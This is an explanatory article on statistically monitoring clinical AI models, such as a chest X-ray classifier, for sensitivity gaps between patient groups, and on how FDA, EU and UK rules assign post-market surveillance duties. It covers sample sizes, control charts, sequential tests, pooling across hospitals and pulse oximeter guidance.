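A model that flags chest X-rays for a disease might catch 80% of the cases in most of a hospital's patients but only 70% in one minority group. To estimate these rates, staff have only a tally of caught and missed cases, which may show a large gap by chance or hide a real one.

In this invented example, the hospital scans 20,000 patients a year, and 5% of them have the disease. A tenth of the patients belong to the smaller group, so that group has 2,000 patients and, at the same 5% rate, 100 true cases a year.

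### How many cases it takes

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that exists. Suppose the monitoring team wants 80% power and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. If both groups supply the same number of cases, each must supply

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Sensitivities of 80% and 70% give (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 cases per group.

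At 5% prevalence, it takes 5,800 patients in the smaller group to supply 290 cases, and 58,000 patients in all. The hospital needs almost three years to scan that many. The wait depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Sensitivity in the smaller group (80% in the larger) | Cases needed per group | Time at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78 | 9 months |
| 70% | 290 | 2.9 years |
| 75% | 1,090 | 10.9 years |

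Equal numbers make sense when the hospital has to pay to confirm each diagnosis. If it already knows everyone's diagnosis, it can use all the cases in the larger group, which has nine times as many as the smaller group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for unequal groups. With that formula, the total is about 36,000 patients, or 1.8 years. Adding more patients from the larger group would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 180 or so cases in the smaller group.

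Some groups are so small that a test can detect only an extreme gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity in a model's predictions must be for a test to detect it in a group of a given size. The same reasoning applies to missed cases. In a group with ten cases, the model must miss at least five before a one-sided test at the 5% level can reject a sensitivity of 80%. In a group with 100 cases, it must miss at least 28.

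### Repeated readings and missing diagnoses

The formula assumes independent cases. Suppose the team collects 290 readings in the smaller group, but they come from 97 patients with three scans each, and the correlation between results from the same patient is 0.4. The divisor from the oximeter audit is 1 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.8, so the readings carry about as much information as 161 independent ones. If the larger group is clustered the same way, the power drops from 80% to about 55%. The team would need 522 readings per group to restore 80% power.

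If the hospital learns the true diagnosis for only a random half of its patients, it needs twice as many patients. Usually, though, verification is selective. Suppose every flagged patient gets a CT scan, but only a random fifth of the unflagged ones do. Each missed case the scans find then counts as five, which also magnifies the effect of chance. The team would need about 1,150 true cases in each group, which would take this hospital more than 11 years. Since the smaller group limits the comparison, the team should confirm diagnoses in a larger share of that group.

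### A yearly test, a control chart or a running bet

The simplest plan is to run one test a year, on a date set in advance. This is easy to explain and has a 5% false-alarm rate. But after one year the smaller group has only 100 cases, so even with all 900 cases from the larger group, the test has about a 55% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. A gap that opens just after one test also goes unexamined until the next.

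A control chart lets staff check more often. It plots a running measure against limits that reflect ordinary variation, and a value outside the limits sets off an alarm. Factories and hospitals already use these charts, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends them for distinguishing a model's normal errors from the effects of an unexpected change.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until a persistent problem becomes obvious. For this model, the chart could start at zero, rise by 3 points for each missed case in the smaller group, fall by 1 for each caught case, and never go below zero. The total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case if sensitivity is 80%, so it stays near zero, but it tends to rise by 0.2 points per case if sensitivity is 70%.

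The team chooses the total that triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 20 points, the chart takes an average of about 70 cases, or a little over eight months, to detect a sensitivity of 70%. It also gives a false alarm about every 550 cases. Raising the threshold to 28 points cuts false alarms to one in about 2,000 cases but delays detection to about 108 cases, or 13 months.

A chart needs far fewer cases than the two-group test, partly because it compares the smaller group with a fixed target of 80% and tests only for worse performance. A single test with the same target and direction would need about 110 cases. However, a chart with a fixed target would also sound an alarm if sensitivity fell to 70% in everyone, even though there was no gap, so the team should run a second chart for the larger group.

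Teams can't simply copy an alarm level from elsewhere. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) set alarm levels to give a chosen false-alarm probability for each hospital and quality measure, because the results depend on patient volume and the usual failure rate. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM charts to track gaps between simulated patient groups. An alarm level tuned on one simulated population gave false alarms or missed real changes in others.

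A sequential test allows staff to look after every case without inflating the chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat such a test as a bet. Here the team would stake an imaginary dollar that sensitivity is below 80%. Each missed case multiplies the stake by 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5, and each caught case multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 0.875. If sensitivity really is 80%, the average multiplier is

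0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

so the bet makes no money on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the team keeps looking. If sensitivity is 70%, the stake reaches $20 after about 110 cases on average.

This works best for a gap that exists from the start. While the model performs well, the stake shrinks, typically to less than a cent after 200 cases. If sensitivity then drops to 70%, the stake takes about 290 more cases to reach $20. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) handle late changes by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up the winnings. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen, but the monitoring team can set how far apart they are on average.

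A team that wants an estimate as well as an alarm can use a confidence sequence, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as a version of the confidence interval that stays valid under continuous monitoring. It is wider than an ordinary interval at any single check.

### False alarms from repeated looks and many groups

Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team runs a 5% test every quarter for three years on a model with no gap, and each test uses only that quarter's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If each test instead uses all the data so far, the chance is lower, about 20%, because the tests share data. A team that kept testing forever would be certain to get a false alarm.

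For a fixed schedule, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of looks, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does for scheduled reviews of a model. With twelve looks, the cut-off for each is 0.42%. This lowers the power at each look, so the team would need about 510 cases per group instead of 290 to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap at any given look. When monitoring has no planned end, there is no number of looks to divide by. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead limits the chance of a false alarm within a moving window, such as the past year.

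Comparing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one is 40%. Dividing the significance threshold by ten would work here too, but it makes real gaps hard to find. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the team reports.

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no gap. To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of comparisons. The team finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.002, 0.008, 0.013 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for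 the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the team reports three gaps. It would report four with no correction, and only one if it divided the 0.05 threshold by ten.

A gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger group. In simulations by Roy and colleagues covering 15 patient traits and 16 diseases, the number of diseases in which a trait showed a significant gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the data could detect. A report should therefore state the smallest gap the test could have detected for each group that showed no significant gap.

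### The case for formal testing

In June 2025, Dolin and colleagues argued that hospitals should monitor clinical AI with formal statistical tests, because these have stated rates of false alarms and missed changes. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They also write that existing checks tend to be manual, occasional and based on average performance.

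One proposal is to test in stages. The team first tests whether the patients or data have changed since the model's launch. If they have, it tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount, and then looks for the groups most affected. The tolerated amount matters because, with enough data, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant.

This plan would miss a constant skin-tone error in an oximeter, because the device's performance would always match its own past. It would also overlook a model that has missed more cases in one group since its first day. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a minimum standard, which a team could apply to each group separately, whether or not the data have shifted. They list finding the affected groups as an unsolved problem.

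Tests of monitoring methods on hospital data have mostly looked for changes in overall performance. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, used control charts to monitor a model that predicted blood culture results at an Amsterdam hospital. The model ran silently for a year, covering 3,035 emergency visits. The area under the ROC curve varied from 0.68 to 0.86 between months without triggering an alarm. Each month had only about 34 positive cultures, so swings that large could be due to chance, but they could also hide a real decline. A subgroup with a tenth of the patients would have had only three or four positive cultures a month.

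Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicted death within two weeks. Their method compares the model's outputs in two sets of patients, so it needs no diagnoses or outcomes. It detected no shift across the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model's area under the curve for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The method found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

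The betting methods have had small trials. The adaptive audit checked an AI system that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system's answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of information. The audit shifted its checks toward the weakest types and usually needed fewer checks than a plan fixed in advance. However, the trial did not compare groups of patients.

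*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, finds little direct evidence on monitoring clinical AI in live use. The statistics behind these methods are sound, but no hospital has yet shown that they detect a subgroup gap early enough to make a difference.

### When the model or its patients change

An oximeter's optics stay the same for as long as a hospital uses that type of device, so the 2020 audit could use readings from 2014 and 2015. Anyone who wants more data on an oximeter can wait for more readings, but data collected on a clinical AI model over a longer period may come from different versions, alert settings and patients.

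Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. The inputs may change, as when a laboratory adopts a new assay. The disease may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the link between inputs and disease may change, for instance because doctors adopt a new treatment. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, changes in patients and symptoms raised one sepsis model's alerts by 43%, and the hospital temporarily switched it off.

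Davis and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether gaps between groups drift too. In a study of 1.74 million operations, they trained models on 2013 data from Veterans hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then checked the models every quarter until 2023. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients, opening a gap that the initial test could not have detected.

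They also tested a second set of models, which they recalibrated whenever overall performance slipped. Updating the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both races but did not close the new gap. It also improved the model's risk estimates more for men than for women, making the gap in that measure wider than it would have been without the update. But updating the readmission model returned a widening accuracy gap between men and women to near its original size. A team should therefore measure gaps again after each update, even if the update helps on average. Because the study was exploratory and tested many trends, its overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

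If the developer replaces the X-ray model with an updated version every year, the team collects only 100 cases from the smaller group for each version, not the 290 it needs. Every version could have a 10-point gap, and the team would never have enough data to show it.

The team can avoid some of this by storing the original images and running each new version on them. Three years of past patients would then provide about 300 cases from the smaller group before the new version goes live. The team would still need current data, because the patients and equipment may have changed and the older diagnoses may depend partly on which patients earlier versions flagged.

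The team should also record the software version, the raw score and the alert setting with every prediction. If the hospital later changes the setting, the team can use the scores to recalculate which cases the model would have flagged, instead of starting the count again.

The team may not know that a version has changed, because product updates are often unannounced, according to Zhou and colleagues. They tested their monitoring method on notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, using rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known update. The method compares each new note with a small sample from before the change, in this case 30 notes, and bets on how the text has changed. It detected the update faster than methods that tracked a fixed measure. One version also reported in words that drafts had become more concise and that clinicians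 had to restructure them less often. An alarm like this shows that the software has changed, which is a good reason to check for subgroup gaps, but it doesn't measure those gaps.

### Pooling across hospitals

Ten hospitals like the one in the example would together scan 58,000 patients in three and a half months. Pooling data across hospitals is often the only way to study a small group before the next update, and the shared monitoring networks that some hospitals are joining make it easier.

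But a pooled average can hide a failure at one hospital. Suppose sensitivity in the smaller group is 80% at nine hospitals and 50% at the tenth, perhaps because of an unusual scanner. The pooled sensitivity is then 77%. To distinguish that from 80% in the larger group, an analyst needs about 2,940 cases per group, which the ten hospitals would take almost three years to collect. With only the tenth hospital's data, the analyst would need 36 cases per group to detect its 30-point gap, which would take less than five months.

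Pooling data across hospitals can also produce a gap that exists at no single hospital. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 85% at hospital A and 65% at hospital B, which uses a stricter alert setting, and at each hospital it is the same for minority patients as for everyone else. If 80% of the minority group's cases come from B and 80% of everyone else's come from A, the pooled sensitivities are 69% and 81%. The model does miss a larger share of minority patients' cases, but the remedy is to change hospital B's alert setting, and retraining the model on more minority patients would not help.

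Analysts can avoid both mistakes by calculating the gap within each hospital before combining the results, and by reporting how much the gap varies between hospitals. Each hospital should keep its own chart to detect large local failures and use the pooled data to detect smaller gaps common to all hospitals.

Patients at the same hospital also tend to have similar results, so the divisor for repeated readings applies here too. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* accounts for this similarity and for the year and season. With 100 cases per hospital, even a correlation of 0.01 gives a divisor of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, so an estimate of average sensitivity across hospitals has only about half the information that the same number of independent cases would provide. The loss is usually smaller when analysts compare groups within each hospital.

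Before pooling data across hospitals, analysts should also make sure that every hospital uses the same software version and alert setting and defines the disease in the same way. The Toronto study found that location mattered even within one city. A model trained at community hospitals had an area under the curve that was 0.05 lower in patients aged 65 or older at academic hospitals.

### Showing that a gap is small

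Finding no significant gap does not show that the groups are equal. In the initial test of the surgical death model, Davis and colleagues found that sensitivity was 8.6 percentage points higher in women than in men, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. The difference was not significant, yet the model could have been missing a much larger share of deaths in women than in men. The test data included about 34,000 operations, but fewer than 30 of the women died.

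To show that a gap is small, the team has to set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest gap it would accept. The team then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least that large until the data rule it out. Singh and colleagues suggest this reversal for internal audits that aim to show a model is fair.

In practice, the team can compare the whole confidence interval with the margin. Here are four possible results with a margin of 5 points, where a positive gap means lower sensitivity in the smaller group:

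| Gap (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 point (−2 to 4) | Any disadvantage is smaller than the margin |
| 10 points (6 to 14) | The gap is larger than the margin |
| 4 points (1 to 7) | There is a gap, but it may or may not exceed the margin |
| 3 points (−8 to 14) | The data can't settle either question |

An ordinary test would call the first and last results "not significant," although only the first is reassuring.

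Proving that a gap is small takes a lot of data. If sensitivity is truly 80% in both groups, the team needs about 1,000 cases in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point disadvantage. That would take the example hospital ten years, or ten such hospitals one year. Ruling out a 10-point disadvantage takes only about 250 cases per group, so a team may be tempted to choose the wider margin.

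The margin should depend on how much harm the gap would do. In the example, a gap of 5 points means five more missed cases a year in the smaller group. Clinicians, and patients from that group, can judge whether that is tolerable for the disease. Five late diagnoses of a slow-growing tumor may be less serious than five of a collapsed lung. Singh and colleagues suggest using the disparity that existed before the model as a guide, but a hospital whose earlier care was very unequal should aim for a smaller gap.

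A useful statement of the margin includes the error measure, the groups, the alert setting, the software version and the level of confidence. For example, "At our alert setting, version 4's sensitivity must be no more than 5 percentage points lower in patients who need an interpreter than in other patients, with 95% confidence." The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive, which is the most likely outcome for a small group at a single hospital.

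## Assigning responsibility for monitoring and reporting

Nobody had a duty to run the 2020 oximeter audit. Sjoding and colleagues ran it because one of them had noticed odd readings and the records needed to check them already existed. Manufacturers, hospitals and the FDA had legal duties concerning the oximeters, but none of them had to compare errors between groups of patients.

An AI model is harder for volunteers to audit, because several organizations each hold part of the information.

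### What each party can see

Suppose ten hospitals like the one in the last example, each with 20,000 patients a year, use the same X-ray model. As before, it catches 80% of cases in most patients but 70% in the smaller group. It also wrongly flags 10% of patients without the disease.

The manufacturer knows which version each hospital runs and may receive the outputs for all 200,000 patients, but it often never learns who was ill. Even if it knew each patient's group, it would see only that the model flags 13.0% of the smaller group and 13.5% of everyone else. Those rates would be the same if the model worked equally well for both groups but 4.3% of the smaller group had the disease instead of 5%.

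A hospital can look up later diagnoses, but a year of cases gives it only about a 55% chance of detecting the gap. It also may not know that the software changed halfway through the year.

The FDA mostly sees incident reports. If staff at the ten hospitals report one missed case in 100, it will receive about 21 reports a year, three of them about the smaller group. With no gap between the groups, it would receive 20, two of them about the smaller group.

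Outside researchers can compare the groups only if they can get the data. The University of Michigan team that tested Epic's sepsis model had data because its own hospital used the model. Some researchers work with the FDA instead. University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* announces joint research on methods for testing AI devices before and after deployment.

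If the ten hospitals matched the manufacturer's version records to their own diagnoses and pooled the results, the smaller group would supply 1,000 cases in a year, more than three times the 290 needed. No current arrangement requires them to do this. According to a summary of an FDA advisory committee meeting, a speaker pointed out that radiology has long used AI without an adequate way to monitor it, and a committee member asked what the FDA should do about a device that works well at some sites and poorly at others.

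### Legal duties and recommendations

Much of what people call the FDA's AI monitoring policy is a draft or a list of questions.

| Document | Standing | Error rates by patient group after release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA incident-reporting rules | US law | Not required |
| FDA quality-system rules | US law | Not required |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices, January 2025 | Draft recommendation | Not required; recommends subgroup testing and suggests a monitoring plan |
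| FDA request for comment, September 2025 | Questions | Not required |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Questions | Not required; lists subgroup tests for use before sale |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Articles 83 and 84 | EU law | Not specifically required |
| British post-market rules | Law in Great Britain | Not specifically required |

FDA rules generally give manufacturers 30 days to report that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they don't have to report malfunctions. These duties begin only when someone suspects the device.

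The quality-system rules govern how manufacturers design, produce and follow up on their devices. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) lists the parts that apply after sale: user feedback, complaints, defective products and improvement. A manufacturer could use these parts to justify a thorough comparison of patient groups, but it could also comply by handling complaints well without ever comparing groups.

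The FDA can order a manufacturer to study certain devices after release, for instance if a failure would be likely to cause serious harm. It orders these studies case by case, for a particular device or type of device, and no standing rule requires them for every AI product.

EU law requires manufacturers to take more initiative. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires them to actively collect and analyze data on a device's performance throughout its life, and Article 84 requires a written plan for doing so. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must also write periodic safety reports that estimate how many people use the device and describe those people. These estimates provide a rough denominator, which incident reports lack. But the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to calculate a false negative rate for each group, so a plan that tracks only overall performance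 could comply.

Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025, including a surveillance plan and periodic reports for most devices. The British regulator, the MHRA, has also tested monitoring methods in its AI Airlock, a program where developers and officials work through regulatory problems together. One of its first projects was a Newton's Tree service for detecting declines in the performance of clinical AI in hospitals. Taking part is voluntary and creates no duty for other manufacturers.

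### The FDA's drafts and questions

The January 2025 draft guidance comes closest to addressing subgroup gaps. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, the FDA asks developers to look explicitly for performance differences between subpopulations when they validate a device. It also suggests that they set up a plan, within their quality system, for finding and responding to performance changes after release. Such a plan could still miss a constant gap that the developer hadn't found during validation.

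The document is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* did not list it among the agency's top priorities. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device center, said in April 2026 that the center planned to finalize it. It is now on the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The only new draft on that list is guidance on generative AI. Final guidance on pulse oximeters is in the second tier, which the FDA will publish if it has the resources. Even final guidance is a recommendation, but manufacturers that want the FDA to clear a product have a strong reason to follow it.

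In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request received more than 100 comments but created no new duties.

Generative AI models are difficult to test fully before sale because they accept open-ended questions and can change when another company updates the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA, in its August 2026 discussion paper, is considering whether to accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterward. The agency also asks how to divide that monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others.

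The paper suggests that a manufacturer could monitor a model by repeating the tests it ran before sale, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or tracking signs of drift. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the tests before sale could cover, including performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. If manufacturers repeated that part after each update, they could catch a new version that performed worse for patients with a particular accent. But a fixed set of test questions would not show how the model performs on a hospital's current patients.

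Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The first part of that argument is sound, and the oximeter's history supports it. But monitoring finds a problem only after the model has affected patients, and it finds problems in small groups last. The trade is much easier to defend if a pooled monitoring system is already running when the device goes on sale.

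Innolitics has also proposed comparing a device's outputs every night with synthetic test cases matched to each site. This could quickly reveal that a supplier had changed the model, but not how often the model fails on real patients who differ from the synthetic ones.

It isn't clear that the FDA could require any of this. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it proposes no policy and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, thinks the monitoring ideas may require such powers. Lenz adds that the FDA has accepted similar trades in principle but has been reluctant to make them in practice. The comment period closed in October 2026 with more than 500 submissions, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

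### Incident reports about AI devices

*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examined 266 reports that the FDA received about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021. Most concerned the data going into the device, such as poor images, rather than the algorithm's output. Staff can notice poor images more easily than plausible wrong answers.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one per device. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and most devices had none. A low count could mean that a device is safe, that nobody noticed its errors, or that hardly any hospital uses it.

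In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a response to the request for comment, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to redesign the reporting form. The current form classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths and has no fields for problems specific to AI. A form that recorded the software version, the score and the alert setting would let the manufacturer reproduce the error, but it wouldn't supply the denominators needed to compare groups.

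Hospitals can also report to ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety. In August 2026 ECRI invited clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, whether or not the tool is an FDA-regulated device. Its staff investigate the reports and share their findings with whoever reported the incident. This helps explain individual failures, such as an alert that went to the wrong ward, but it is still passive reporting.

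### Whether existing controls are enough

Companies argued in comments to the FDA that the agency already has the rules it needs. AdvaMed, a device industry group, wrote that duplicate or overly detailed requirements could harm safety and innovation, and that no single monitoring method suits every device. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, pointed out that manufacturers already analyze device logs and complaints. The oximeter maker Masimo also supported an approach based on each device's risk, according to MedTech Dive.

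MDMA made a narrower argument about locked models, which stay the same until the manufacturer changes them. It said these may carry less risk than models that keep learning from new data, and may not need monitoring after release.

Both arguments have some merit. A tool that measures organ size on a scan needs different checks from a sepsis alert, so a rule requiring the same method for both would waste effort. A locked model is also easier to monitor, because staff can pool cases over several years without mixing versions.

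A locked model can still fail one group more than another, as oximeters did for decades. Patients and medical practice also change while the model stays the same. The pneumonia model in the study by Davis and colleagues was locked, and it developed a racial gap.

The existing controls are also weakest where subgroup gaps are likely to arise. As Lenz points out, the quality-system rules call for new checks after release when the manufacturer changes the design, so a drop in performance without a design change might not trigger a check. Device logs record the model's output but usually not whether it was right. Complaint handling was already mandatory for oximeters, but it didn't expose their bias.

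A sensible rule could give manufacturers the flexibility they want by letting them choose their own methods, but require them to report the error rate, with a confidence interval, for each specified group at the threshold where staff act. For a low-risk tool, a check every few years might be enough.

Hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association (AHA) wrote that many hospitals, particularly small rural ones, lack the staff, and that they can't easily find flaws in a model whose workings they can't see. It asked the FDA to require monitoring based on risk, ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. The American College of Surgeons also assigned the job to vendors.

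This would put the cost on the party that earns money from the device. However, manufacturers need the diagnoses in hospital records to count missed cases, so hospitals will have some work to do whoever pays. The AHA also suggested that the FDA focus on tools for diagnosis and treatment and leave out decision support and administrative software. Depending on where the FDA drew the line, that could exclude many deterioration alerts.

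Patients who commented wanted to know when AI affects their care and when a model is updated. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient group, listed harms that incident reports seldom capture, such as extra appointments and confusion about a changed treatment plan. A hospital could count some of these from its records. For example, if a model sends more patients from one group for unnecessary repeat scans, those scans will be in the records even if nobody files a report.

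### The FDA's contract with ECRI

On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. The contract could provide the link between hospitals that has been missing.

Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work in somewhat more modest terms. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he says that ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate devices over time and is looking for US hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals. Yesil (2026), a physician, adds in the blog post *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that recruitment will continue until March 2027 and that ECRI plans public dashboards based on more than 12 months of data. If so, results are unlikely before 2028.

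The system's ability to find subgroup gaps will depend on what data the hospitals send. A dashboard of alert counts and software failures would be easy to build but would miss a gap like the oximeter's. To find one, ECRI would need the model's output, the eventual diagnosis and the patient's group for each case, along with a sample of patients the model did not flag. It would also need enough hospitals that serve the groups in question. If only large academic hospitals volunteer, the results may not apply to the rural hospitals that are least able to check the models themselves.

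### Software outside the device rules

A hospital can't assume that the FDA oversees every model it uses. The Congressional Research Service notes that even developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a device. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive says that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," because companies focus on functions that don't trigger device rules.

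Hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create rules for models developed and used within academic medical centers, separate from the rules for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. For now, a hospital that builds and uses such a model may also be the only organization checking it.

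Other federal rules cover some decision support through certification requirements for health record software. ECRI's *AI Resources* reports that a proposal called HTI-5 would remove more than half of these requirements, including some on clinical decision support. If it takes effect, hospitals may have to ask vendors for information that vendors are currently required to supply.

Patients face the same errors regardless of the software's legal status. A hospital should therefore keep one list of all the models that influence care, including those it built itself, and monitor each according to the harm its errors could cause.

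### A workable division of tasks

No party can do the whole job, but each can do the part for which it already has the information.

| Party | What it should do | What it should give the others |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Combine results from its customers, calculate error rates by group for each version, and correct the product | Version history, raw scores and advance notice of updates |
| Hospital | Match outputs to later diagnoses, check some unflagged patients, and watch how staff respond | Results by patient group and alert setting |
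| Shared network | Apply the same definitions everywhere, and compare groups within each hospital before pooling | Regular reports that the manufacturer doesn't edit |
| Regulator | Decide which groups and error measures a report must cover, and act when a manufacturer doesn't | Public findings, with the number of patients behind them |
| Outside researchers | Repeat the analysis and search for groups nobody suspected | Methods and results, including null results |

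The manufacturer should pay for most of this, because its product creates the need and it can spread the cost over all its customers. But the manufacturer shouldn't be the only one to analyze the data. Barker and Wilson's study of Masimo's oximeter may well be correct, but readers would find it easier to trust if someone outside the company had run it.

A hospital can put most of the manufacturer's duties into the purchase contract without waiting for new laws. The contract should give the hospital access to every score and require notice before any update, including an update to a model that the manufacturer licenses from another company. It should also let the hospital share results with a network and researchers. Hospitals have the most bargaining power before they sign, and buying as a group gives them more.

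Small hospitals need the network most. One that scans 2,000 patients a year, with the same mix as in the example, would see ten cases a year in the smaller group and take 29 years to collect 290. In a network, it could contribute its ten cases each year and rely on the pooled result for everything except large local failures.

Someone also needs the authority to act on what the monitoring finds. Schabacker advises hospitals to assign this authority before introducing a tool. The bedside clinician should be able to override a single output. A named person on each shift should be able to suspend the model for a whole unit, and a different person, such as the chief medical information officer, should decide when it is safe to turn it back on. Schabacker also warns that having a clinician glance at each image offers little protection unless the hospital checks how often clinicians catch the model's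 errors.

If the network finds a gap larger than the agreed margin, it should notify the manufacturer and every hospital using that version of the model at the same time. Each hospital can then decide within days whether to change its alert setting, add a manual check for the affected group or stop using the model. The manufacturer should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to explain the gap and propose a correction. The regulator should receive the underlying counts even if no one has reported an injury.

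## Correcting a device or a model

The FDA responded to the 2020 oximeter audit about two months later, on February 19, 2021, by warning doctors and patients that pulse oximeters can be inaccurate. It listed skin pigmentation among the possible causes, along with poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. Such a warning is quick and inexpensive to issue, but it doesn't change the oximeters themselves.

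Changing the devices has taken far longer. In November 2022, a panel of outside advisers told the FDA that prescription oximeters performed differently in dark and light skin and that this put patients at greater risk. The panel recommended a standard way to assess skin tone and a lower A_RMS limit. It also asked the agency to examine other causes of the difference, such as weak blood flow. The FDA published a proposed approach a year later, and a second panel broadly agreed with it in February 2024. The agency had planned to issue draft guidance in fiscal 2024 but missed the date, according to MedTech Dive. It released the draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, on January 7, 2025.

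The FDA's oximeter guidance is still a draft, so the 2013 recommendations still apply nearly six years after the audit. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the guidance on its "under construction" list, below the two tiers of documents it meant to publish that year. For fiscal 2027, the FDA has moved it up to the second tier, as Taylor reports.

### What the draft recommends

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
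|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Paired readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | Two people or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% |
| A_RMS | Typically 3 or 3.5 points, depending on the sensor | Below 3 points for every sensor, with 95% confidence |
| Difference in bias between skin tones | No limit | Below 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85%, with 95% confidence |

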